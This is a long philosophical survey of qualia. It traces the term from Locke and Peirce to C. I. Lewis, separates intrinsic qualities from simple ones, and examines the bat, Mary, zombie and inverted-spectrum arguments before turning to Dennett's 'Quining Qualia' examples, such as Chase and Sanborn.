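# Qualia: whether the concept is coherent, and whether experiences are simple or compound

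## What "qualia" means and what is in dispute

In philosophy of mind, qualia (singular quale) are the felt qualities of experience, such as the way a lemon tastes to someone or the way a stubbed toe hurts. Philosophers argue about them mostly because they seem hard to fit into a scientific picture of the brain. Even if neuroscientists could trace every signal between tongue and cortex when a person bites a lemon, it would still seem fair to ask why the bite tastes the way it does, and why it tastes of anything at all. The philosopher Joseph Levine coined the term "explanatory gap" for this apparent failure of physical facts to explain experience.

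People who argue about qualia often mean different things by the word. *The origins of qualia* (Crane, 2000) gives some examples. Ned Block answered the question of what qualitative states are with Louis Armstrong's reply about jazz, that anyone who has to ask will never know. Michael Tye and Gilbert Harman reflected on their own visual experience and thought it just as obvious that it contained no qualia. Daniel Dennett denied that qualia exist at all. Crane found this disagreement odd, and it is, because qualia belong to how things seem, which philosophers ought to be able to agree on. By contrast, philosophers who disagree about whether numbers exist can at least agree on the arithmetic that numbers might help to explain.

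### One mouthful of coffee

When someone drinks coffee, we can distinguish the drink, its flavour, the tasting, and what the tasting is like. The drink is a hot brown liquid with caffeine in it. Most people treat its flavour as a feature of the coffee. Two drinkers can argue about the flavour, and a café can change it by buying other beans. The tasting is an event that happens to one drinker and lasts a few seconds. Philosophers call what the tasting is like for that drinker its phenomenal character. The tasting also has other properties, such as its length and its causes in the mouth and brain.

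In everyday speech, bitterness is a property of the coffee, but many philosophers treat it as a property of the experience of tasting it. Crane raised the same puzzle about retsina, a Greek wine. Someone who learns what retsina tastes like seems, at first sight, to have learned something about retsina. The phrase "how the coffee tastes to you" is also ambiguous, a point Crane credits to M. G. F. Martin. It can mean how things are with you while you drink the coffee, or how the coffee appears to be while you drink it.

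In *A Theory of Sentience*, Austen Clark gives the two readings separate names. An apple looks red, feels cold and tastes sweet, and these "phenomenal properties" characterise how it appears. "Qualitative properties" are the properties of the eater's inner state that make the apple appear that way. The inner state need not itself be red or cold. Clark adds that "qualia" had been used for both kinds of property and had acquired too many theoretical commitments for him to use it as a neutral word.

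### Four senses of the word

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Qualia*, Michael Tye distinguishes four senses of the word, ranging from one that almost nobody rejects to one that few people now defend.

| What "qualia" refers to | What the definition claims about them | Concept |
|---|---|---|
| The qualities a person finds on attending to what an experience is like | Nothing further about their nature | Minimal |
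| Properties of sense-data, inner non-physical objects of awareness | Intrinsic and non-representational | Ancestor of the intrinsic concept |
| Properties of experiences | Intrinsic, non-representational, open to introspection, and solely responsible for phenomenal character | Intrinsic |
| Properties of experiences | Intrinsic, ineffable, nonphysical, and known without possibility of error | Traditional, roughly |

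On the intrinsic concept, qualia are non-representational features of an experience, meaning features it has besides what it represents. A painting of a dalmatian represents a dog, but it also consists of blobs of paint with their own colours and shapes. Similarly, an experience may represent the coffee as bitter and also have features of its own, which could differ between two drinkers whose experiences represent exactly the same flavour. Tye thinks this has become perhaps the most common use of "qualia".

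The last row is only a rough match for the traditional concept because the lists vary. In Dennett's own list, as Crane quotes it, qualia are ineffable, intrinsic, private and directly apprehensible in experience. Being private is different from being nonphysical, since a brain state could be entirely physical and still be one that only the person who has it is aware of in a certain way. An argument that refutes one list may therefore not refute the other.

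Defenders of qualia have objected to their opponents' definitions of the term. In *Qualia*, Ned Block (1995) begins with the ways it feels to see, hear, smell or have a pain, and asks who could deny that there are qualia in that sense. He thinks the controversy is over whether anyone can fully describe them in terms of what experiences represent, what they do, or what people think about them. Dennett's definition had included the claims that beliefs about one's own qualia cannot be wrong and that qualia have no scientific nature. Block replies that these claims come from letting an opponent define the term. He holds that people can make mistakes about their qualia, that science can study them, and that they might turn out to be physiological states. He even allows that their scientific nature might be relational, which seems to conflict with Tye's classing him as a believer in *intrinsic*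 qualia. The two descriptions may be compatible if the relations hold inside the brain, but the label alone could mislead readers about Block's view.

According to Crane's survey, Tye denies that visual experience has qualia, yet in his encyclopedia entry he takes it for granted that there are qualia. These positions are consistent because he accepts the minimal concept of qualia, and as he points out, one can do that while rejecting all the others.

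Even the minimal concept of qualia doesn't fully settle which mental states have them. Most writers agree that perceptions, bodily sensations, emotions and moods have a felt character, but they disagree about thought. Galen Strawson holds that understanding a sentence has a feel of its own, and Block counts both thoughts and desires among the states with a felt character. Tye thinks that nothing felt remains once you take away the inner voice, images and emotions that come with reading.

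### How the word changed its object

An idea from John Locke's *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690) still shapes the debate, though the word "qualia" came into regular use two centuries later. Locke held that the senses supply the mind with simple ideas, such as the coldness of ice or the whiteness of a lily. Each has one uniform appearance that the mind cannot divide. The mind can only combine simple ideas into complex ones, such as the idea of a lily. Locke thus claimed both that felt qualities are in the mind and that the basic ones have no parts.

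Charles Sanders Peirce, the founder of American pragmatism, brought the word "quale" into philosophy. Tye and Crane both date his use of it to 1866, but the passage they cite, in Peirce's *Scientific Metaphysics*, may well be later, since it appears close to a lecture in which he mentions argon, a gas unknown until the 1890s. Peirce writes in the passage that purple has its own quale, even though it is just red mixed with blue, and that every work of art, every day, every week, and a person's whole consciousness each have one too. He thought a person could have a quale without noticing it. He imagined a man who sees everything in one intense green and pays it no attention because he has nothing to compare it with. For Peirce, that green is still the way things look to the man. According to the philosopher Brian Keeley, "quale" and "qualia" appear regularly in philosophy and psychology from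 the 1870s onward.

The American philosopher C. I. Lewis gave the word its technical use in *Mind and the World Order* (1929). He divided knowledge into what the senses give, which he called "the given", and how the mind interprets it. He used "qualia" for the recognisable characters of the given, which could recur in different experiences. He held that qualia were not properties of physical things, because a blue thing stays blue while producing different colour qualia in different situations. He also thought one quale could replace another throughout a person's experience without affecting anything of practical interest to that person.

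Many readers, including Tye, take Lewis's qualia to be properties of sense-data. G. E. Moore had introduced the term "sense-data" in lectures of 1910–11, and H. H. Price gave the standard illustration in 1932. Looking at a tomato, Price could doubt that it was a tomato and not painted wax, or even that any material thing was there, but he could not doubt that something red and round was present to his mind. He called this a sense-datum. Used this way, the term assumes little. Crane shows that the stranger claim, that sense-data are non-physical, comes from a further argument. According to that argument, a person might have exactly the same experience with no tomato there, so what is present to the mind cannot be the tomato and must be some other, non-physical object. Lewis himself described qualia as belonging to the event in which the given is presented, but Crane thinks it does little harm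 to call the given a sense-datum and qualia its properties. Clark finds Lewis using "qualia" both for how things appear and for properties of inner states.

By the later twentieth century most philosophers had given up sense-data but kept qualia. They no longer believed in non-physical objects standing between a drinker and the coffee. Herbert Feigl had meanwhile connected qualia to the mind-body problem in a 1958 essay, and the question became how a physical creature could have states with such qualities. Crane reconstructs the case for treating qualia as properties of experience as an argument by elimination. The physical properties that cause colour experience are complicated and match perceived colours poorly, and two people might experience the same surface differently, so the felt quality does not seem to belong to the surface. Without sense-data, only the experience is left to have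 it. A philosopher who thinks the bitterness is in the coffee will reject the first step of this argument, and the rest depends on that step.

### Intrinsic is one thing, simple is another

A property is intrinsic if a thing has it in itself, and relational if the thing has it only through its relations to other things. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates the contrast with mass and weight. An astronaut's mass is the same on the Moon as on Earth, but her weight changes because weight depends on gravity. A quality is simple, or atomic, if it has no parts or internal structure. An experience is compound if its felt quality has parts or structure, whether or not the person notices them.

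Whether a property is intrinsic and whether it is simple are separate questions, though they are easy to confuse because "in itself" and "all on its own" sound alike. A tile is square in itself, but squareness has structure, since it requires four equal sides and four right angles. A geometrical point has no parts, yet it can have the relational property of being two centimetres from another point. Both questions are open for the taste of coffee. It might contain a sour part and a burnt part and still depend on nothing outside the experience. Or it might have no parts and be the taste it is only because of how it differs from the tastes of tea and chocolate.

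Peirce explicitly inferred that a quality considered in itself has no parts, because it is considered apart from everything else and "the parts of a sensation are really other sensations." But setting a thing apart from everything else excludes only what lies outside it, and its parts lie inside. The inference works only if a part of an experience is always a separate experience, which someone who believes in compound experiences will deny. Peirce also argued that a feeling must be able to fill the whole mind, and that if it had parts, they would be in the mind too, so the whole feeling could not have the mind to itself. But a whole can fill a space that its parts are also in, as a crowd can fill a square.

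"Simple" is also ambiguous. *Qualia z punktu widzenia Peirce'owskich kategorii* (Kłóś 2015), a study in Polish of Peirce's categories, contrasts Peirce with the American philosopher Nelson Goodman. Goodman, writing in 1951, divided the stream of experience into concrete pieces and the pieces into qualia, the atoms of his system, which are simple because they cannot be divided further. Peirce's quale is the whole of a moment's experience before anyone has analysed it. It is simple in the sense that it has not been divided, so it may still have parts.

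### Four questions under one word

Two theories of mind come up often in this report. Physicalism is the view that everything, including the mind, is fundamentally physical. Functionalism is the view that a mental state's causal role makes it the kind of state it is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* uses the example of pain, which on this view is whatever state warns of danger and causes avoidance in response to certain stimuli.

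Whether qualia threaten physicalism or functionalism depends partly on how the word is defined. David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson, whom Crane cites, note that some writers use it for non-physical properties, which makes qualia incompatible with physicalism from the start. Others use it for intrinsic properties that no causal role captures. These conflict with functionalism, but showing that they conflict with physicalism takes further argument, since a brain state could have intrinsic properties too. In fact, Block thinks the strongest arguments for qualia assume that a person's qualia cannot differ without some difference in the brain.

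Someone who asks whether there are qualia may therefore be asking any of four things:

- Is the concept coherent, or do its usual ingredients clash, as Dennett argues?
- What are the qualities qualities of? They might belong to the tasting or to the coffee as it appears, and much turns here on transparency, the claim that attending to an experience reveals only the qualities of what one experiences.
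- Do the qualities have parts?
- Does an explanation of experience need the concept at all?

Whether the concept of qualia is coherent and whether experiences are simple or compound are separate questions, and an answer to one doesn't settle the other. A professional coffee taster who picks out acidity, sweetness and a burnt note in one mouthful has some reason to think that its taste has parts, even if she has no view on whether those parts belong to the coffee or to her tasting of it. Peirce thought the concept sound and denied that a quale has parts. Paul Churchland, whom Marc Champagne (2016) quotes at length in *Can Pragmatists Believe in Qualia?*, thinks most sensations are complex. For example, a child may not realise that the taste of her first ice cream resolves into sweetness, creaminess and strawberry. But Churchland rejects the idea that physical science will never explain such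 qualities. Champagne instead concludes from the ice cream example that anyone who keeps dividing a complex experience must eventually reach simple qualities.

Whether explanation needs the concept of qualia depends largely on what philosophers use it for. Block treats qualia as the data that a theory of consciousness has to explain. Crane accepts that experience seems to present something to the person who has it, and that a theory must account for this, but he concludes that the history of the word "qualia" should discourage philosophers from using it about perception.

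## The case that experiences have qualities of their own

Defenders of qualia usually begin by arguing that anyone can safely use the minimal concept, and then argue from there to the intrinsic one. Most critics accept the first step but resist the second.

### Fixing the word by examples

Schwitzgebel tries to defend a minimal concept of phenomenal consciousness in *Phenomenal Consciousness, Defined and Defended as Innocently as I Can Manage*, a 2016 reply to the illusionist Keith Frankish. Frankish had argued that people who believe in phenomenal consciousness either load the concept with doubtful claims, such as that nobody can be wrong about their own experience, or strip it down until only a tendency to make certain judgements is left. Schwitzgebel thinks they can avoid both by defining it through examples, as someone might explain "furniture" by listing tables, chairs and lamps and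 ruling out sinks and vacuum cleaners.

Schwitzgebel's positive examples include the bright shapes that appear when you press your palms against your closed eyes, the taste of a drink, a mental image of the Eiffel Tower, sudden fear on the road, and dreams. His negative examples include the growth of your fingernails, the absorption of fat in your gut, and your standing readiness to answer "twenty-four" if someone asks for six times four. Phenomenal consciousness is the most obvious thing that the positive examples share and the negative ones lack. He keeps disputed cases off both lists so that the definition doesn't settle them in advance. One such case is the feeling of your feet in your shoes when you aren't attending to them.

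He also does not assume that experiences are simple, ineffable, intrinsic, private or immediately apprehended, and he suspects that each of these claims is false of at least some experiences. His definition would fail if the positive examples had nothing important in common, but he thinks that unlikely. Frankish accepted the definition as a neutral description of what a theory of consciousness must explain, but thought his opponents had been defending something more substantial. Frankish has a point, since a definition that an illusionist can accept does not support intrinsic qualia.

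The case can also start from felt resemblance. In *Introspection and Phenomenal Character*, Shoemaker describes qualia as the properties that make perceptual states qualitatively alike or different. He explains this likeness by its role in one person's mental life. For example, a person can tell coffee from tea only if the two give her different experiences, and she can recognise coffee only if it tastes something like the coffee she had before.

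Shoemaker defines qualia by their role rather than by a list of examples, but his definition still doesn't go as far as the intrinsic concept. He finds it unclear what an intrinsic feature of an experience would be, because an experience is a state of a person and not a separate thing. He prefers to say that having an experience with a certain quale is an intrinsic feature of the person. He also came to think that qualia are representational by nature, and that each one represents a way for things to appear, such as looking blue to a certain kind of creature.

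### The bat's point of view

Nagel (2024), in *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?*, reprinted his famous 1974 essay on the mind-body problem alongside a newer one. Most bats perceive the world by sonar, judging the size, distance, shape and motion of things from the echoes of their own shrieks. A person can try to imagine having webbed arms and hanging upside down in an attic all day. But that is imagining what it would be like for a person to behave like a bat, when the question was what it is like for the bat. Nagel's argument runs roughly as follows:

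1. There is something it is like for a bat to perceive by sonar.
2. Only a creature that can take up the bat's point of view, at least roughly, can form a conception of what it is like.
3. Creatures with very different points of view can all understand a physical description of the bat.
4. So no physical description of the kind now available captures what it is like for the bat.

Science often explains things without relying on a particular point of view. A Martian without eyesight could understand lightning, because there is more to lightning than how it looks. Nagel argues that experience is different, because how things are from the bat's point of view is what needs explaining.

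Nagel thought that nobody yet understands how physicalism could be true, but he did not conclude that it is false. He thought there might still be evidence for it. Suppose someone who has never heard of metamorphosis locks a caterpillar in a safe and finds a butterfly there weeks later. That person has good reason to think the butterfly was once the caterpillar, without any idea how. Nagel also did not claim that experiences are private. A point of view in his sense is a type that many individuals share, so one person can often say what another's experience is like.

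Nagel does write that if mental processes are physical, then there is something it is like, "intrinsically", to undergo certain physical processes. In a note he explains that the link between such a process and what it is like to undergo it would be necessary, unlike the link between a cause and its separate effect. That is weaker than saying that the felt quality involves no relations. For example, what it is like to miss an old friend might involve a relation to the friend and still be something that only a creature capable of missing people could grasp. Tye lists Nagel among the believers in intrinsic, non-representational qualia, but the bat example can't justify that. A better reason is Nagel's separate claim that no account of functional or representational states fully captures experience, since a robot might have those states and feel nothing.

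### Mary leaves the room

Frank Jackson objected that physicalism leaves out information. He thought Nagel had raised the wrong objection, because physicalism makes no special claims about what people can imagine. *Epiphenomenal Qualia* (Jackson, 1982) begins with a man called Fred, who sorts ripe tomatoes into two groups and makes the same groups again after someone shuffles them. Fred sees two colours where everyone else sees red, and they look as different to him as yellow and blue. Scientists could learn everything about his eyes, brain and behaviour and still want to know what the extra colour is like.

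Jackson then makes the same point with ordinary colours. Mary is a brilliant scientist who has to study the world from a black-and-white room, through a black-and-white television. She learns every physical fact about colour vision, and then someone lets her out.

1. Before her release, Mary has all the physical information about colour vision.
2. On her release, she learns something about what it is like to see colours.
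3. So some information about experience is not physical information.
4. Physicalism implies that all information is physical, so physicalism is false.

Jackson counted facts about functional role as physical, so Mary already knows what causes experiences of red, what they cause, and how they resemble and differ from other colour experiences. She is useful to believers in intrinsic qualia because she seems to know all the relations and still lack the quality. But she knows only the relations that physical science can describe. If seeing a colour consists in some further relation to it that she has never stood in, what she learns when she first sees red need not concern anything intrinsic. The story also doesn't settle whether she learns about her experience or about the first red rose she sees, which is the same puzzle as the one about retsina.

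David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow replied that Mary gains no information. On their "ability hypothesis", knowing what it is like to see red is a kind of know-how. Mary can now recognise red things by sight, imagine red and remember seeing it. Tye, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, tests this against one exact shade, red-17. Someone looking at a red-17 rose knows what it is like to see that shade. But human memory for colour is coarse, so she could not reliably tell it from red-18 later, or imagine red-17 in particular. She therefore seems to know what it is like to see red-17 without having the abilities that the hypothesis says make up that knowledge.

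Block adds an objection he credits to the philosopher Brian Loar. Mary can reason that if this is what it is like to see red, then it is similar to what it is like to see orange. The words after "if" have to express something true or false, and an ability is neither. Lewis and Nemirow may be right that Mary gains new skills, but it is hard to believe that she gains nothing else.

Block prefers a different reply, that Mary gains a new concept of a property she already knew about. A phenomenal concept is a way of thinking about a type of experience that lets someone recognise it from the inside. The reply relies on the fact that one thing can fall under two concepts. A reader who knows that Cicero was an orator can still learn something on hearing that Tully was an orator, even though Tully is Cicero. Papineau points out that dualists believe in phenomenal concepts too, but think these concepts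 refer to non-physical properties. Some dualists argue that Mary makes a real discovery only if her new concept picks out a new property. Physicalists deny this, though they haven't agreed on a theory of phenomenal concepts. Tye came to think that the idea of a phenomenal concept might be confused.

If this reply works, Mary's story supports neither intrinsic qualia nor dualism. Block notes that a phenomenal concept might pick out a relational state of the brain, or even a functional state. Mary could then recognise the state without being able to tell that it was relational.

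### Jackson's change of mind

In 1982 Jackson held that qualia have no effects on the physical world. He said the hurtfulness of a pain only seems to make people avoid it, much as one image in a Western seems to cause the next. The audience sees Lee Marvin's fist move and then John Wayne's head, but the film and projector produce both images.

Jackson had rejected his own argument and become a physicalist by the late 1990s, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism*. In *Postscript on Qualia*, he argues that Mary's knowledge of what it is like to see red has a purely physical cause, and that people shouldn't hold opinions that go beyond the best account of what caused them. He concludes that what she learns cannot go beyond the physical facts.

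Jackson then had to explain why it seems so obvious that it does. He suggests that the answer lies in how people usually find out about relations. A traveller who lands in Chicago has to gather information from several places to learn whether the weather is typical for the season, whereas she can see at a glance that something is round. On his new view, sensory experience delivers highly relational information just as quickly. He thinks people therefore mistake it for information about something's intrinsic nature, and since it plainly isn't about intrinsic *physical* nature, they conclude that it must be about something non-physical.

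Jackson also rejects the popular view that the physical facts guarantee what experience is like even though nobody could deduce it from them. In *Mind and Illusion*, he compares the case with heat. Someone with a full account of how the molecules in a gas behave could in principle work out its temperature. If that were impossible, people would have no reason to believe that the gas had a temperature as well as moving molecules. He concludes that Mary could in principle have worked out what red is like before she left the room, which is much harder to believe than that she gained a new concept.

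In *Conversation with Frank Jackson* (Sobrado, 2025), Jackson said he still believes in qualia, but only if the word means a distinctive way of knowing how one's senses represent things and nothing more.

Robinson (2016), in *Why Frank should not have jilted Mary*, thinks that Jackson gave up too soon. Mary's story doesn't imply that qualia have no effects unless every physical event has a purely physical cause, and Robinson sees no obligation to accept that assumption. The assumption is the weak point in Jackson's new position, at least for anyone who isn't already a physicalist. In the *Postscript*, Jackson uses only one sentence, in brackets, to dismiss the idea that non-physical qualities act on the brain.

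### Zombies

A zombie, in the philosophical sense, is an exact physical duplicate of a person that has no experiences. It drinks coffee, praises the flavour and complains when the cup is cold, and there is nothing it is like to be it. The argument from zombies is short:

1. People can clearly conceive of a zombie.
2. Whatever they can clearly conceive of is possible.
3. If zombies are possible, a person's physical make-up doesn't guarantee that she has experiences.
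4. Physicalism implies that it does, so physicalism is false.

Physicalists usually dispute the step from conceivable to possible. Tye uses himself as an example. He can conceive of turning out not to be Michael Tye, perhaps because he is an impostor who has been misinformed about his past. But if he is Michael Tye, he could not have been anyone else. Jackson avoided relying on zombies even when he was a dualist, because some people sincerely deny that zombies are possible, and at least one philosopher who had thought they were possible had begun to doubt it.

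Nagel explains why zombies would seem possible even if they weren't. To imagine a pain, you put yourself into a state that is a little like being in pain. To imagine a brain state, you put yourself into a state like that of seeing it. Because these are separate acts of imagination, you can always do one without the other, so the pain and the brain state will seem separable whether or not they are. Nagel finds no contradiction in the idea of a zombie, but he suspects that experiences and brain states are inseparable aspects of one thing for which nobody yet has a concept.

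If zombies are possible, the felt character of experience is neither a causal role nor anything else physical, because zombies have all our physical properties but no experience. It might still be relational, since experience could consist in a non-physical relation to what one perceives, which people have and zombies lack. Philosophers who think qualia are intrinsic and *physical* can't use the argument, since on their view a duplicate brain has the same qualia.

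These philosophers need a duplicate that matches a person in function but differs in material. Block imagined a billion people in China each playing the part of one neuron, signalling to one another by radio and controlling an artificial body. If that system could work just as a brain does and feel nothing, causal role would not be enough for experience, though physical make-up might be. William Lycan, a functionalist, accepts that the system would have experiences. He thinks people resist the idea only because they are so small compared with the system. Shoemaker argued in the 1970s that a full functional duplicate would believe it was in pain, and so could not lack experience altogether. But he thought its experiences might have different qualities from ours.

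### Swapped colours

Perhaps tomatoes look to one person the way grass looks to another, although both call tomatoes red and stop at the same traffic lights. This is the inverted spectrum, and of the four arguments it comes closest to supporting the intrinsic concept:

1. Two people could sort, name and react to colours alike, and see the same things as red, while red things look to one of them the way green things look to the other.
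2. The felt character of their experiences would then differ without any difference in function or in the colours represented.
3. So neither function nor the colours represented determine felt character.

Block gives the swap a physical basis. In his example, red things produce one pattern of activity in Ann's visual cortex and green things produce another, and in Ben the patterns are reversed. A functionalist can answer that the local pattern isn't the whole experience. Ann's and Ben's patterns for red things both come with a tendency to say "red" and to group tomatoes with blood and fire hydrants, so they may be two ways of having the same experience. Believers in inversion can't easily insist that the local pattern alone determines the experience, because they also tend to say that nothing known about the brain explains what experience is like, and Block concedes that they are stuck at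 this point.

The argument is stronger when the colours are swapped within one person. In *Phenomenal Similarity*, Shoemaker suggests that people believe in inversion between persons mainly because they can imagine it happening to themselves, where memory would reveal it. Block describes such a case in four stages. You begin with normal colour vision. Surgeons then fit devices in your visual system that swap the colours, so that ripe tomatoes look the way green apples used to. In time you adapt and call tomatoes "red" without thinking, though you still remember how they once looked. Finally you lose that memory. You now function just as you did at the start, but it seems that tomatoes look different from how they did then.

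Critics of the story have to say at which stage it goes wrong. Dennett, who offers surgical thought experiments of his own, attacks the second and third stages. Block thinks the third is the most vulnerable, because the way tomatoes look to you might change while you are relearning all your responses to them, and he knows of no way to rule this out.

Tye raises a further problem for physicalists who believe in inversion. Inversion between two people who are identical molecule for molecule is just as easy to imagine, yet physicalists have to say it is impossible. They therefore need a reason to trust their imagination when the two people merely function alike. Block answers that we can describe how someone might bring about inversion between functional duplicates, for instance by genetic engineering. This is a fair answer, but it works only if the qualities would stay the same while the person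 adapted.

Shoemaker's argument requires much less than a perfect, undetectable swap of colour experiences. The pigments in people's eyes vary a little, so a green that looks pure to one normal observer looks slightly bluish to another, and there is no good reason to say that either is misperceiving it. This difference in how the green looks is real, and it shows up in what people say. Whether a complete swap could go unnoticed is a separate question, which depends on how symmetrical the relations among colours are.

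Even a successful inversion would not establish that qualia are intrinsic features of experience. In *Transparent Experience and the Availability of Qualia*, Loar (2002) tries to imagine someone who sees a cucumber as having the colour he calls "red". He ends up imagining that the cucumber appears to have a different feature, which does not yet establish anything about a feature of the experience. Shoemaker builds his theory on this reading, accepting inversion while holding that felt character is a kind of representation. Block's Inverted Earth, a planet where both the colours and the colour words are swapped, is meant to pose a harder problem for representationalists.

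### Acquaintance and revelation

Much of the appeal of these arguments comes from the idea that people know their own experiences directly. A doctor has to infer that a patient is in pain, but the patient seems to be aware of it without inference. Philosophers call this direct awareness acquaintance. One reply to Jackson's argument also relies on it. This reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the acquaintance hypothesis, holds that Mary becomes acquainted with a quality but learns no new fact.

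Loar thinks that a quale is by nature open to direct attention, and he has no idea what a felt quality would be if nobody could attend to it. To find one, he suggests comparing seeing a lemon with a perfect hallucination of a lemon, disregarding the real lemon, and attending to what the two experiences still share. He also says that qualia appear non-relational, but relational properties can appear that way too, as the weight of a suitcase does. Shoemaker doubts that people can single out an experience and inspect it. He thinks they are only ever aware *that* they are having an experience of a certain kind.

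Jackson has an explanation of how people could come to believe they are acquainted with qualities even if there were none. He told Sobrado that seeing yellow is like recognising a face. People recognise a friend without first listing the features that make the face familiar. In the same way, Jackson thinks, the visual system picks up where a surface lies in a complicated order of hue, saturation and brightness, and the viewer seems to be confronted with a single plain quality. This explanation doesn't prove that there are no such qualities.

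Revelation, a stronger claim than acquaintance, is the view that having an experience shows you the essential nature of its quality. Looking at a glass of water, by contrast, doesn't show you that water is H₂O. Saul Kripke argued that people pick out pain by how it feels, and that how it feels is essential to its being pain. If so, it is natural to think that someone in pain already knows what pain is, as revelation implies.

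Revelation would also answer a physicalist objection to the zombie argument, that pain might have a hidden physical nature that makes zombies impossible even though people can conceive of them. If feeling a pain reveals its whole nature, none of that nature is hidden. For the same reason, a believer in revelation will find it hard to accept that experiences have hidden parts. If the taste of coffee consists of a sour part and a burnt part, being made of those parts presumably belongs to its nature, so tasting the coffee would reveal them. A believer in revelation can accept that a drinker might miss the parts by not paying attention, but can't so easily accept parts that careful attention would never find.

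Without revelation, if a taste seems simple, that is only weak evidence that it is. Antonin Broi (2020) argues against revelation in *Revelation and Phenomenal Relations*, starting from the fact that qualities such as loudness and brightness come in amounts and resemble one another. Philosophers usually think these relations depend only on the qualities themselves. If so, something in the nature of two loudnesses makes one greater than the other, and a believer in revelation should be able to say what it is. That isn't easy, because a loud note doesn't seem to contain a quiet one with extra loudness added.

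### Who needs simple qualities?

None of the four arguments depends on whether felt qualities have parts. A scientist deaf from birth who then heard her first chord would learn what a chord sounds like, whether or not that sound has parts. A zombie would lack compound experiences as well as simple ones, and one compound taste could be swapped for another just as one colour could.

Most of the defenders don't claim simplicity either. Schwitzgebel calls phenomenal consciousness a "foundationally simple concept", but he means that nobody can define the concept by breaking it into other concepts, and we can have such a concept of something complicated. Loar says that visual qualia are highly detailed and that any normal visual experience has an indefinite number of them. Block allows that qualia might be brain states, which have many parts. Shoemaker is harder to place because he thinks that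 anyone who reflects on an experience becomes aware of its felt character. That might be hard to reconcile with felt character having parts that reflection never reveals, but someone could be aware of the whole without being aware of each part.

Nagel comes closest to the view that experiences are compound. He believes that experiences have an intrinsic character, but in his newer essay he says that we have yet to discover the full intrinsic character of thirst. He also says that the theory he hopes for would need a new account of how mental parts make up wholes.

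That leaves Locke and Goodman, who built simplicity into their accounts, and the dualists who rely on revelation to defend the Mary or zombie argument. Those dualists didn't set out to argue about parts, but if tasting something reveals the essential nature of its taste, they have to deny that the taste has parts nobody could find by tasting.

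## The argument that the concept is confused

Dennett (1988), in *Quining Qualia*, argues that people don't know even roughly what they mean when they talk about how an experience feels. The arguments from bats, Mary, zombies and swapped colours all rest on the assumption that they do. The title comes from a joke dictionary based on philosophers' names, where to "quine" something means to insist that it doesn't exist, or doesn't matter, when it plainly does.

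Dennett accepts that people have experiences and that experiences have properties. When coffee tastes bitter to someone, something happening in that person makes it taste bitter rather than sweet. But he denies that any of these properties is special in the ways philosophers have supposed. He also thinks the confusion starts in everyday thinking, so anyone who falls back on a modest, everyday notion of qualia must first show that it is sound. He compares qualia to *élan vital*, the life force that some biologists once believed in. A biologist today could use the phrase as a name for DNA, but that would be foolish, given what the phrase used to imply.

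He uses fifteen "intuition pumps", short stories meant to bring out what people are inclined to think and then change it. He doesn't offer a formal proof, because he thinks proofs need well-defined terms.

### How the juice tastes

Dennett watches someone enjoy cauliflower, which he can hardly bear to smell, and supposes it must taste different to that person. Food also tastes different to him at different times. His breakfast orange juice tastes much less sweet after a bite of pancake with maple syrup, and coffee roughly restores the earlier taste. It seems harmless to conclude that there is such a thing as the way the juice tastes to him at a given moment, and to ask whether it is the same as a minute earlier.

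He calls this step "the big mistake". It assumes that we could in principle subtract from the episode of drinking the juice what stimulated the tongue and everything the drinker is then inclined to believe or do, and still have the taste left over. He objects because he thinks nothing would be left, not because the subtraction is hard to do reliably.

Dennett tests whether readers make this assumption by imagining a winery that replaces its tasters with a machine. Someone pours in a sample, and the machine prints a chemical analysis and a verdict, perhaps that the Pinot is velvety but lacks stamina. The imagined machine is more accurate and consistent than any human taster. If you are still sure that, however well its internal states do their job, it lacks something people have when they taste wine, you have the concept Dennett is attacking.

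The missing something is a quale in the traditional sense, which means it is ineffable, intrinsic, private and directly known. Drinkers can't tell each other exactly how the wine tastes to them, and no test of behaviour or physiology could compare their experiences of the taste. An intrinsic property need not be simple, as the example of the square tile showed. Dennett says that being intrinsic seems to imply being simple, but his main argument doesn't depend on this.

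### Two ways to turn the grass red

The old objection to the inverted spectrum was that nobody could ever confirm it. Dennett imagines a machine that feeds your visual experience into his brain. With his eyes closed, he reports a yellow sky and red grass, which seems to prove that you and he see colours differently. Then a technician reinserts the plug the other way up, and Dennett reports a blue sky and green grass. The only way to decide which way up the plug belongs is to rely on what the two people say about colours, which is what the machine was supposed to check.

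Philosophers hoped to avoid the problem by putting the swap inside one person, as Block does. You wake up to red grass and a yellow sky, and you seem entitled to conclude that your qualia have changed. But Dennett points out that surgeons could have produced that morning in either of two ways:

1. They inverted an early channel, for instance in the optic nerve, so that everything further along receives the opposite of its normal signal. By hypothesis, this inverts your qualia.
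2. They left the early channels alone and inverted the links to memory that let you compare today's colours with yesterday's. By hypothesis, this leaves your qualia as they were and changes only your reactions to them.

You would be equally startled, and say the same things, whether the look of the grass or your memory of it had changed. Your evidence is that the two don't match, which doesn't show which one changed. You rely on memory to compare your past and present experiences, as the story about two people relied on the cable to compare theirs, and memory is no easier to check. Without outside help, you know as little about whether your own qualia have changed as about whether someone else's match yours, which is a problem if qualia are the things people know best.

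### Chase and Sanborn

Dennett's main example involves two coffee tasters, Chase and Sanborn, whose job is to keep Maxwell House tasting the same. Both loved the coffee when they started the job about six years ago, but neither likes it now. Chase says it tastes just as it always did, but he has become a more sophisticated drinker and no longer likes that taste. Sanborn says his standards haven't changed. He thinks something has gone wrong with his taste buds, or with whatever processes their signals, so the coffee no longer gives him the taste he loved.

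Either man could be wrong about what changed. Chase believes that his qualia have stayed constant while his standards have changed, and he may be right. But his standards may have stayed the same while his qualia drifted too slowly for him to notice, which would put him in the situation Sanborn describes. Sanborn may likewise be right that his qualia have changed and his standards haven't. But his standards may have risen without his knowing, and he may misremember the old coffee, much as people find that a desk from their childhood is smaller than they remember. For either man, both qualia and standards may have shifted somewhat.

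Dennett thinks someone could insist that people are never wrong about such things only by emptying the claim of content. He borrows an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein, in which a person says "But I know how tall I am!" and lays a hand on his head to prove it. Chase is claiming more than that, because he means to deny that he is in Sanborn's situation.

Tests would help up to a point. If Chase can't recognise the same coffee twice within a few minutes in a blind tasting, nobody should trust his comparison across six years. If physiologists found a fault close to Sanborn's taste buds, his account would be more plausible. But everything Chase says and does comes from his qualia and his reactions together, so no test of his behaviour could detect a small shift in one offset by a small shift in the other. His private opinion also comes from both, so it is no better as evidence. Dennett compares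 him to someone who wonders whether he has a fever or just feels feverish, and who needs a thermometer to find out even though the temperature is that of his own body.

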